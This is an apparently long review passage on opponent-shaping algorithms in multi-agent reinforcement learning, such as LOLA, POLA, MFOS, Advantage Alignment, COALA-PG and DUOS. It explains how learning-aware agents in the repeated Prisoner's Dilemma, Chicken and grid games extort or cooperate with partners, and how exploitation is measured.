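A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner that will adapt to it, which is false when both agents use LOLA. This error can lead to large losses in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and either can swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a driver scores 1 for going straight when the other swerves, −1 for swerving when the other goes straight, and −100 if they collide. A LOLA agent soon learns to go straight to teach its partner to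 swerve. It scored 0.94 against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged about −86.

One could replace the assumption of a naive partner with that of a LOLA partner, then with that of a second-order LOLA partner, and so on, but Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, show that this series doesn't always settle down. They look directly for a pair of updates, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are each correct about the other:

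$$f_1 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Two neural networks produce the updates, and training reduces the amount by which they violate these equations. The resulting method, COLA, worked over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it earned a nearly optimal total but did not find tit-for-tat. Its high score therefore tells us little about how it would fare against a defector.

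Researchers had suspected that the mistaken assumption also caused another of LOLA's faults, that it can push players away from a point where both ought to stop. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with two cyclists who face opposite ways on a tandem. They pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, each finds it easier to pedal forwards, and their efforts conflict if both do. In terms of reward,

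$$V_1 = 2x - (x+y)^2, \qquad V_2 = 2y - (x+y)^2.$$

Neither player has a reason to change its force when $x + y = 1$, and if they push equally hard there, each gets 0. Two LOLA agents each push harder, expecting the other to ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, their total force settles at about 1.33, and each gets −0.44. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Willi and colleagues later proved that correctly predicting each other's updates doesn't solve the problem, since these consistent updates can also push players away from points where neither has a reason to change.

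Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the part of the update that steers the partner by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Setting $p = 1$ gives LOLA, and $p = 0$ gives LookAhead, an older method that predicts the partner's next step but doesn't try to alter it. LookAhead reliably settles near stable points but mostly defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping lowers $p$ whenever shaping would oppose LookAhead's direction, and shrinks it towards zero as the players' ordinary gradients vanish. It keeps LookAhead's guarantee of settling and played tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

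LOLA's results also depend on how the agents' policies are parameterised. An agent can store its probability of cooperating as $\sigma(\theta)$ or as $\sigma(2\phi)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Both forms can express the same behaviour, but a gradient step with the same learning rate changes the probability four times as much in the second. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that such differences can determine whether agents cooperate. When the policy was a table of five probabilities, LOLA could always find tit-for-tat once they had tuned its settings, but it never did after they expressed the same probabilities through a different combination of parameters.

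Their method, POLA, limits how far the agent's behaviour changes in each update, whatever happens to its parameters. The agent looks for the policy $\pi_1'$ that maximises

$$V_1\left(\pi_1',\ \pi_2'(\pi_1')\right) - \beta\, D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_1'),$$

where $D$ measures how differently the old and new policies act, $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing, and $\pi_2'$ is the policy that the partner would adopt if it solved the same kind of problem without trying to shape anyone. An exact solution wouldn't depend on the parameters at all, but agents can only approximate it, with many simulated games per update.

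Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against an opponent that always defected, whereas LOLA agents often learned to defect permanently. In the Coin Game, POLA agents earned close to the maximum, while LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. Zhao and colleagues caution that these LOLA results aren't directly comparable with the original 80%, but LOLA's success in the game evidently depended on details of the set-up. POLA worked nearly as well when the agents had to infer each other's policies.

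All three repairs still need second derivatives, either the product $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}$ in LOLA's update or something equivalent. Agents have to estimate these from sampled games, and the estimates are noisy. The repairs also account for only one or a few steps of the partner's learning.

### MFOS: a game whose moves are policies

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), which served as a comparison for Reciprocator, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a game that Lu and colleagues call the meta-game. Each round of the meta-game is a complete repeated game between two policies. MFOS chooses its policy for that round after seeing the policies both players used in the previous one, and the partner then learns from the round in its usual way. After 100 rounds the meta-game ends, both players start again from random policies, and MFOS adjusts its rule for choosing policies.

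MFOS maximises its total reward over all 100 rounds, so it can accept a loss early on to make its partner easier to exploit later. It doesn't need to be given the partner's learning rule, because it observes the effects of that learning. It also doesn't need second derivatives, because ordinary reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search can train the rule MFOS uses.

The table gives the average rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, on the same scale as LOLA's, with MFOS's reward first.

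| MFOS's partner | MFOS | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| MFOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner would have earned more by defecting in every round, which guarantees at least −2. MFOS first played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperative enough, then alternated between plain defection and something close to extortion. The naive learner changes its policy only gradually, so it was still cooperating when MFOS defected. To remove this delay, Lu and colleagues trained MFOS against a partner that sees MFOS's next policy and adopts the best response to it. MFOS still earned −0.71, now with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

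The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained MFOS in two ways and reported the better outcome for each pairing. The −0.73 comes from the evolutionary search. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, MFOS and LOLA earned −1.03 and −1.02, which amounts to mutual cooperation. The evolutionary result still confirms Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that a wider search could exploit LOLA.

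Two MFOS agents mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, but they needed staged training to get there. The meta-game, like the game inside it, has many equilibria, and two agents learning it independently can end up in a bad one. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with MFOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same contrast as typical of the method, with training against naive learners commonly producing exploitation and training against another shaper producing reciprocity. A likely reason is that a shaper, unlike a naive learner, can reduce the payoff of an agent that tries to extort it.

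In the Coin Game, the partner's network had too many parameters for MFOS to take as input. MFOS instead used the games from the last round to produce a short list of numbers that adjusted its own policy for the next. It earned 44 points against a PPO learner, which lost 25. Two MFOS agents playing each other earned 21 each, and two PPO learners earned 4 each. The PPO learner facing MFOS learned to pick up a larger share of its own coins, so MFOS had taught it restraint while showing little itself.

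MFOS looks ahead to how a partner will learn, but it needs a lot of training because each training example is a partner's entire course of learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents a simplified version for larger games, but that method also learns to shape a partner by observing it learn over many episodes.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to one extra product in the ordinary policy gradient. Their method uses a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better a round turned out for a player than the player could expect in that situation:

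$$A_i(s, a, b) = Q_i(s, a, b) - V_i(s),$$

where $a$ is the agent's move and $b$ its partner's. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes a move more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

The method assumes that the partner is trying to maximise its own reward, and that it chooses each move with a probability that grows with what the move is worth to it:

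$$\pi_2(b \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q_2(s,b)\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, a partner that is indifferent between two moves picks each half the time. If one move becomes worth a point more, the partner picks it 73% of the time. Here the agent can steer its partner's choices by changing what they are worth through its own later behaviour, whereas LOLA steers its partner's parameters through a predicted learning step.

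The derivation takes three steps. First, if the partner's choice probabilities depend on the agent's policy, the agent's gradient gains a term for each round $t$,

$$A_{1,t}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_2(b_t \mid s_t),$$

which is positive in directions that make the partner more likely to repeat moves that were good for the agent. Under the assumption about the partner, this equals $\beta A_{1,t} \nabla_{\theta_1} Q_2(s_t, b_t)$. (The constant that makes the partner's probabilities add up to 1 drops out on average, because the agent's advantages average zero in each state.)

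The value of the partner's move, $Q_2$, depends on how the agent acts afterwards. By the usual policy-gradient argument, $\nabla_{\theta_1} Q_2$ is a discounted sum over later rounds $k$ of $A_{2,k}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_k \mid s_k)$. So the agent can reward a good move by becoming more likely to make later moves that benefit the partner.

Finally, Duque and colleagues regroup the double sum by the round in which the agent acts. Everything that multiplies the agent's current move then fits into a modified advantage:

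$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{1,k}\right) A_{2,t}.$$

The added term multiplies the partner's current advantage by the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. It therefore favours moves that benefit the partner when the interaction has gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner when it has gone badly.

### How the sign flips

If two players in the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate half the time, each expects 2.25 points per round. When only the current round's payoffs count, a player's advantage is 0.75 when both cooperate, −2.25 when it cooperates with a defector, 2.75 when it defects on a cooperator, and −1.25 when both defect.

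In the table, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the players have played one earlier round, and the partner cooperates in the current one.

| Previous round | Agent's move now | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | 2.75 | −2.25 | −2.73 | 0.02 |
| Only the agent cooperated | Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | −2.73 | −1.98 |
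| Only the agent cooperated | Defect | 2.75 | −2.25 | 8.20 | 10.95 |

A naive learner uses only its own advantage, which always favors defection, by 2.75 to 0.75. With the added term, cooperation scores higher after mutual cooperation, and defection scores much higher after the partner has defected on the agent. These rankings are the same if the partner defects in the current round. But with these numbers, the term's weight $\beta$ must exceed about 1.1 for cooperation to score higher even after mutual cooperation.

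After a previous round of CC, CD, DC or DD, the agent's past advantage is positive, negative, positive or negative, respectively. These signs match tit-for-tat's cooperation probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. After DC, for example, the agent has exploited its partner and its past advantage is positive, so the term now favours cooperating. In this game the agent's own payoff reveals what its partner did, so an agent that tracks only how well it has done ends up copying its partner.

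The agent calculates these products only during training, and its finished policy may respond faster or slower than they suggest. In practice, Duque and colleagues replaced the discounted sum with a plain sum of past advantages divided by the number of rounds, which they found worked better. This gives the agent's early experience more influence. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, with expectations held at 2.25 points, the discounted sum turns negative after two defections by the partner, and the plain sum after four.

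### What the formula preserves and what it requires

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because every move a player makes there is worth exactly what the player expected. Advantage Alignment therefore doesn't push players away from equilibrium, as LOLA tends to. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term gives players no way out of it, so it has to act early, while the agents still vary their behaviour. Duque and colleagues also use stored earlier versions of each agent as training partners, which gives an agent practice against policies less cooperative than its current one.

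"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" shows that older shaping methods also multiply one player's advantages by the other's. LOLA's shaping term does this under a technical condition on the partner's parameters. LOQA, an earlier method from the same group, introduced the assumption about the partner's choices. Its shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's apart from one scaling factor.

An Advantage Alignment agent needs its partner's rewards during training to estimate the partner's advantages, but it doesn't need the partner's parameters or any second derivatives. Since the method changes only the advantage, a designer can add it to standard policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, including those that train language models.

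### Experiments with small networks

Duque and colleagues trained agents with small recurrent networks on 16-round games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Across ten training runs, the finished policies closely resembled tit-for-tat. Training took 50 minutes on a single graphics processor.

After training, frozen agents played the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid against agents they had not trained with. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with a player that never takes its partner's coins, and a player that takes every coin could not exploit them. LOQA agents did about equally well. Cooperation with the unconditional cooperator is notable because a selfish agent would have earned more by taking that player's coins. The shaping term rewards an agent for treating a learner well, and the agent still treated its partner well when that partner couldn't learn.

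The Negotiation Game adds moves on a continuous scale. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, and an agent that bids $p$ against its partner's $q$ gets

$$\frac{p \cdot v}{\max(5,\ p+q)},$$

where $v$ is what the item is worth to it. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Take two items, one that each agent prefers. If both bid 5 for everything, each agent gets 3 points. If both bid 5 for the item they prefer and 1 for the other, each gets about 4.3. Raising the lower bid always brings the bidder a little more.

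PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents that received the sum of both rewards, like the prosocial agents with $\alpha = 0.5$, did well with each other but never learned to retaliate when ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents began by bidding high, gradually lowered their bids as their partner did, and held their own against a player that always bid 5. But training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues evaluated each agent at its best point in training. This weakens the evidence, because the results don't show where training would have ended.

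### A shared orchard

With more than two players, the term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of all the others' current advantages:

$$A^*_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{i,k}\right) \sum_{j \neq i} A_{j,t}.$$

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) restates the rule in the same form. The factor for past treatment is the same for every partner, regardless of which one was responsible for that treatment. An agent that one partner has treated badly therefore has a reason to hurt all of them, a general problem with reciprocity in groups.

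Duque and colleagues tested this version in Commons Harvest, which resembles Harvest but has seven agents and six bushes of apples. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. The score is the copies' average reward, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an exploiter trained for a billion steps gets 1. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, and the highest score among the other methods was 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a contest and chose the best agent from ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

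The agents' behavior depended on the weight $\beta$. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, agents each guarded a bush, fired at anyone who approached and ate with moderate restraint. This policy produced the score of 1.63. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the bushes on fixed routes and left some apples on each. These agents earned the most as a group when they had the orchard to themselves, but they did poorly in the tests because the greedy agents exploited them.

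## How attempts at extortion can end in cooperation

An agent that shapes its partner can exploit it, as MFOS did with naive learners. But two MFOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat with each other. Two of Press and Dyson's fixed extorters instead end up defecting permanently, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected.

Learners can escape mutual defection because each can respond to the incentives that the other creates. Suppose two of these extorters, X and Y, each with a factor of 3, are stuck there, and Y begins to cooperate after 10% of mutual defections. X's strategy still ensures that X's average exceeds 1 point by three times as much as Y's does. Both averages must rise above 1, because every outcome except mutual defection gives the players more than 2 points in total. Y's average rises to about 1.23 points per round and X's to about 1.70. X has the same reason to cooperate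 more, and if both make the change, each averages about 1.73. An extorter's policy therefore rewards any patient learner for cooperating, including another extorter.

### From extortion to cooperation in three steps

Meulemans and colleagues developed this idea into an explanation of why learning-aware agents cooperate. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent receives a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator −1. The agents had memory-one policies, so they could calculate the agents' long-run rewards exactly.

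They began by training a learning-aware agent against naive learners. Let $\theta_2^{(m)}$ be the naive learner's parameters after $m$ learning steps. The learning-aware agent chooses its own parameters $\theta_1$ to maximise its total reward over the partner's whole course of learning,

$$\sum_{m=0}^{M} J_1\left(\theta_1,\ \theta_2^{(m)}\right),$$

taking into account that $\theta_1$ affects each of those steps. The resulting policies closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, and agents found them even when they started from permanent defection.

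The researchers then had two of these trained extorters learn against each other, and both became cooperative. Each agent now followed the gradient of its own reward and treated the other's policy as fixed, just as a naive learner does. But each extorter started with a partner that already rewarded cooperation, whereas two untrained naive learners each start with a partner that ignores what they do.

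The last step was to combine both kinds of training. In a mixed population, a learning-aware agent follows a weighted sum of two slopes,

$$p\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\sum_{m=0}^{M} J_1\left(\theta_1, \theta_2^{(m)}\right) + (1-p)\,\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1\left(\theta_1, \theta_3\right),$$

where $p$ is the weight on naive partners and $\theta_3$ holds the parameters of another learning-aware agent. Naive partners push the agent away from defection and towards extortion, and learning-aware partners push it from extortion towards cooperation. Mixed populations reliably learned to cooperate across 32 runs. Populations of learning-aware agents alone stayed in mutual defection, because they never met a partner whose learning they could observe and so never learned to reward cooperation.

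Permanent defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed population. A permanent defector can gain by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its partner cooperated, because this teaches naive learners to cooperate more. The change doesn't lower its payoff against another permanent defector, because that partner never cooperates. Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy teaches naive learners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat for this reason still cooperated fully with each other.

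The same account explains when LOLA cooperates. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some naive learning steps from its current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is also an extorter, so the agent is subject to both pressures. With 20 steps, the simulated partner has become an ordinary naive learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. Two LOLA agents that each simulated 20 steps earned little reward with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of their policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted that learner, so it was not simply defecting. Adding the ordinary slope against the real partner improved the LOLA agents' rewards.

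### COALA-PG: giving a move credit for what it teaches

Agents can calculate these slopes exactly only if they know each other's policies and the game is very small. To train neural networks from experience, Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). The agent plays a series of games with the same partner and remembers all of them, so it can respond to how the partner has changed. A naive partner updates its policy after each game. Because a single game is too noisy to learn from, each update uses a batch of $B$ games played in parallel.

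A move affects the rest of its own game. It also slightly changes what the partner learns, which affects all $B$ games from then on. COALA-PG therefore multiplies the usual policy-gradient term for each move by

$$G = \frac{1}{B}\left(R_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b=1}^{B} R^{(b)}_{\text{later}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's reward in the rest of the current game and $R^{(b)}_{\text{later}}$ its reward in all later games of the $b$-th parallel series.

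Suppose $B$ is 16 and a defection gains the agent 1 point now but loses it 0.1 points later in each of the 16 series. The total loss is 1.6 points, so the agent should cooperate. The MFOS rule, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from published code, averages the later rewards over the batch but doesn't divide the current reward by $B$. Under this rule, the gain of 1 outweighs an average loss of 0.1, so the update favours defection. The learning signal for shaping weakens as the batch grows.

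The researchers tested this with recurrent networks in series of 20 games, each lasting 10 rounds. When all partners were naive learners, COALA-PG agents taught them to cooperate in the early games and exploited that cooperation towards the end. When 75% of partners were naive, the agents also learned to cooperate with each other, without being told which kind of partner they had. Groups trained with the MFOS rule ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents without naive partners. A COALA-PG agent could still lead an MFOS agent to cooperate, and each earned about 0.85 per round, close to the 1 point for full cooperation.

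Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) only partly reproduced these results in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They rebuilt COALA-PG without access to any released code, and their version learned to exploit naive learners. In a mixed population, however, it scored 0.035 on their test for recovered cooperation, below the pass mark of 0.5. The reconstruction may lack some detail of the original, but independent evidence for cooperation between COALA-PG networks is still missing.

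Meulemans and colleagues also built CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. Apples appear in one column and dirt in another, and no apples grow once there are three patches of dirt. An agent can fire at its partner to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to fire less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the competing methods, because less fighting and less dirt meant more apples for both players.

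In a mixed population, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly among themselves and fired less. Naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch here, so the researchers started them as copies of the learning-aware agents. The naive learners in this experiment were therefore already competent players.

### Adapting within a single game

COALA-PG needs two kinds of agent, one that updates its parameters quickly and one that observes those updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of Meulemans and colleagues, argue that one kind can fill both roles. Their agents are sequence models, networks that process the whole history of a game and can adjust to a partner without changing any parameters. This is called in-context learning. Within a game, such an agent adapts to its partner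 much as a naive learner would. Between games, training changes its parameters and can teach it to exploit how its partners adapt.

The researchers trained these agents on 100-round games with the same payoffs as before. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one strategies with five random probabilities of cooperating, including one for the first move. The agents had to work out what kind of partner they faced from how it played.

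An agent has no reason to cooperate with most of these random partners. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 2. If a partner responds only to the agent's last move, steady cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. When those probabilities are random, one partner in eight meets this condition. An agent in such a population mainly learns to watch its partner.

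Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. One was a standard policy-gradient method, advantage actor-critic (A2C). The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards in a game. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value $\hat{Q}$ of each move, then chooses moves with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\,\hat{Q}(x,a)\right),$$

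where $x$ is the history so far and $p$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games and repeat the process, so each round of training builds on the improved play.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. They learned to defect against each other when they trained only with other learning agents. The same happened when they trained with varied partners but received a description of each partner at the start, which gave a memory-one partner's exact probabilities or identified the partner as a learning agent. An agent with this information doesn't need to learn from its partner's behaviour, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

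For predictive policy improvement, the first comparison is harder to interpret than the second. When Weis and colleagues removed the varied partners, they also replaced the network's initial training data, taken from games between random memory-one strategies, with sequences of random moves. Either change could have contributed to the collapse.

### Testing the mechanism one stage at a time

Agents could end up cooperating for reasons other than extortion, so Weis and colleagues tested the proposed steps separately. They trained one agent only against random memory-one strategies, with no other learning agents. The agent still learned to adapt within each game, moving towards the best response to its partner.

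They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent. It exploited the frozen agent's tendency to adapt and got more cooperation than it gave. With predictive policy improvement, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point from full mutual cooperation. With A2C it earned about 1.25, though the irregular play suggested that it had found a more complicated weakness in its partner.

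Finally, the researchers paired two of these extorters and let both keep learning. Agents trained with predictive policy improvement became more cooperative within each game, and further training reinforced this change until they cooperated reliably. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

Weis and colleagues attribute those reversals to unstable training. Another possible reason, based on Meulemans and colleagues' account, is that the final stage removes the varied partners that encourage agents to keep adapting. A2C agents did settle on cooperation in the full mixed population, where those partners remained. The staged tests are strong evidence that this route to cooperation exists, but the A2C results leave it unclear how reliable the last step is on its own.

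These experiments all used one two-player game with two moves, one set of payoffs and small networks with 128 hidden units. Random memory-one strategies are easy to generate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is no equally obvious way to produce suitably varied partners for a game like Cleanup. Weis and colleagues suggest that their findings could extend to large language models, which also learn in context from varied data, but they didn't test any. They also didn't test the finished cooperators against new agents trained to exploit them. In the staged experiment, an agent's ability to adapt made it vulnerable to such training.

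### DUOS: a learning rule found by training

In DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), Lee and colleagues trained a network to act as the rule for improving a policy instead of deriving a rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes as input the states, moves and rewards the agent experienced, along with the agent's own payoff table. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of the five situations in a memory-one policy, and the agent adds each number to its log-odds of cooperating in that situation. Adding 1, for example, raises a 50% probability of cooperating to 73%.

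DUOS doesn't see its partner's policy, parameters or rewards. Its policy starts at random with every new partner, so its results must come from the rule. Lee and colleagues first trained the rule to earn a high average reward over 100 matches, giving 40% of the weight to naive learners, 40% to copies of itself and the rest to partners that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then trained other networks to exploit the rule and added these to its training partners.

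The Prisoner's Dilemma had the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the last of 50 matches between DUOS and a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90. The learner could have secured at least 1 point per round by always defecting.

DUOS achieved this by teaching its partner to cooperate and then exploiting it before the partner could unlearn the habit, rather than by using a fixed extortion strategy. When the researchers used its final policy unchanged from the first match, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's exploitation is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves a cooperating partner with more than it would get from mutual defection.

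Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. Copies from different training runs, which had learned different versions of the rule, did similarly well. But this doesn't clearly show that mutual extortion turns into cooperation, because when DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two rewards. Each copy had the same objective as the prosocial agents with $\alpha = 0.5$, so cooperation was in their shared interest from the start.

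### A tournament of learners

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with eight other learning methods. Each pair played 50 matches in a row, and a method's score was its average reward against the other eight. DUOS came first with 2.18 points per round, ahead of a version of LOLA with 1.96. It earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings, but never by more than 0.27 points. As with tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, a high total mattered more than finishing ahead of each partner.

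Even without the pairing in which it exploited the naive learner, DUOS would average 1.93, ahead of LOLA's 1.83 on the same basis. The extra training against exploiters made no clear difference to DUOS's score in this game.

Reciprocator, the agent that returns good and bad treatment, came seventh with 1.64. Even the naive learner outscored it when the two met, by 1.93 points to 1.08, although Reciprocator had access to its partner's policy and payoffs and had extra practice matches before each update. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, reported near-complete cooperation between Reciprocator and a naive learner. The difference suggests that Reciprocator's success depends on how its partner learns or how long they play.

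The tournament also left out two important competitors, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, so the ranking doesn't show whether DUOS would beat them. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Advantage Alignment for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but none of six training runs reproduced the published policy. LOQA passed their check in one of three runs with its published settings and in none with the settings in its released code. The only version of COALA-PG in the tournament was trained against naive learners, and it came last.

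In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five. The researchers had to use a simpler kind of rule there, which could only rescale or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. After training, the rule always multiplied that step by between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS learned almost exactly like a plain policy-gradient agent and showed no sign of shaping its partner. It averaged 0.048 points per step, while the leader, a simplified descendant of MFOS called SHAPER, averaged 0.334. Reciprocator came last, but the test ran for only 16 episodes, and its influence on partners typically appears after about 25.

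Extortion needn't lead to cooperation in other games either. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS against MFOS in Chicken, using the rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the drivers get 3 points each if both swerve and 0 if they collide. Neither agent swerved often, and DUOS averaged 0.11 points and MFOS 0.30. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken learned to swerve, and it earned 0.98 points while MFOS earned 3.87.

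### Cooperation among equals, exploitation of others

The ability to shape a partner can lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on what the partner can do in return, but two agents with that ability don't automatically cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, MFOS and SHAPER earned only 1.42 and 1.35 points per round against each other, not far above the score for mutual defection. Lee and colleagues had trained both only against naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues' account predicts this outcome, because the agents had learned to extort but never had to learn from another extorter.

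No pair of different methods in that tournament reached 3 points each, the score for full cooperation. LOLA and the naive learner came nearest, with 2.90 and 2.60, followed by LOLA and DUOS, with 2.76 and 2.58. The near-perfect cooperation occurred between agents that used the same kind of rule and had trained for such encounters, so "equals" has to mean more than equally capable agents.

When a naive learner faces a DUOS agent, its designer has a reason to replace it with a second DUOS agent, because the reward would rise from 0.90 to about 2.93. But the first DUOS agent's reward would fall from 3.96 to about 2.93, so its owner has no interest in helping simpler learners catch up. Replacing every naive learner would also create a difficulty, because Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate only while they still had naive learners to train against. Weis and colleagues' results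 suggest that agents could train against fixed random strategies instead, which would do less harm because no one cares about the rewards those strategies lose.

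## What exploitation is, how it is measured and what limits it

The naive learner that DUOS exploited earned 0.90 points per round, less than its partner's 3.96 and less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. An agent can suffer either of these losses without the other. Neither comparison shows whether the loss would keep growing in a longer game.

### Three kinds of loss

An agent can earn less than its partner and still earn more than it would by always defecting. Against Press and Dyson's extorter, an unconditional cooperator earns about 1.91 points per round to the extorter's 3.73, but an agent that always defects earns only 1.

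Comparing an agent with a defector also requires some care. Over ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, a defector earns 50 points and tit-for-tat earns 30. Tit-for-tat has passed up 20 points, but nobody has exploited it. A better comparison is with what the agent could guarantee itself against any partner. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call this the minimax value:

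$$v_i = \max_{\sigma_i}\,\min_{\sigma_j}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_j)\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the two players' strategies and $u_i$ is the agent's payoff. A strategy is $\epsilon$-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than $\epsilon$ below this value. In the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma the value is 1 per round, because a defector gets at least 1 whatever its partner does. An agent's shortfall is the amount by which its total falls below that guarantee. (Lerer and Peysakhovich's safety measure makes a similar comparison, but only against a trained defector.)

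The third kind of loss has no limit, because the gap or the shortfall keeps growing for as long as the game lasts. The table shows all three kinds for agents that meet a permanent defector.

| Agent | Scores after 10 rounds (agent, defector) | Behind partner | Shortfall | Behind partner and shortfall after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 9, 14 | 5 | 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0, 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 and 100 |
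| Prosocial agent, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0, 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 and 100 |

The prosocial agent has still done well by its own standard, so a test for exploitation has to count the agent's own reward and leave out the value it places on its partner's reward.

### Why starting cooperation carries a risk

Some loss is unavoidable for any agent that can start cooperation with a stranger. The argument has four premises.

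1. Two strangers can begin to cooperate only if at least one of them cooperates before it has seen the other do so.
2. At that point the agent cannot distinguish a partner that will reciprocate from one that will always defect, so it treats both alike.
3. Cooperating with a defector pays 0, which is 1 point less than defecting guarantees.
4. A permanent defector never lets the agent earn more than 1 in a later round, so the agent cannot win the point back.

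So some possible partner would leave any such agent at least 1 point short. If the agent makes the opening move only with probability $q$, the expected shortfall is at least $q$. Roman and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that an agent cannot cooperate with total safety, since a partner can always respond by defecting.

An agent can avoid the risk by never being the first to cooperate. Suspicious tit-for-tat, for example, defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A partner can exploit this agent only after cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 points. The agent therefore never has a shortfall, but two such agents defect forever. The second premise also fails if the agent already knows something about the stranger, such as its reputation.

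Against a permanent defector, an agent's shortfall equals the number of times it cooperates. The argument establishes only that this number is at least one for an agent that starts cooperation.

### How small the loss can be

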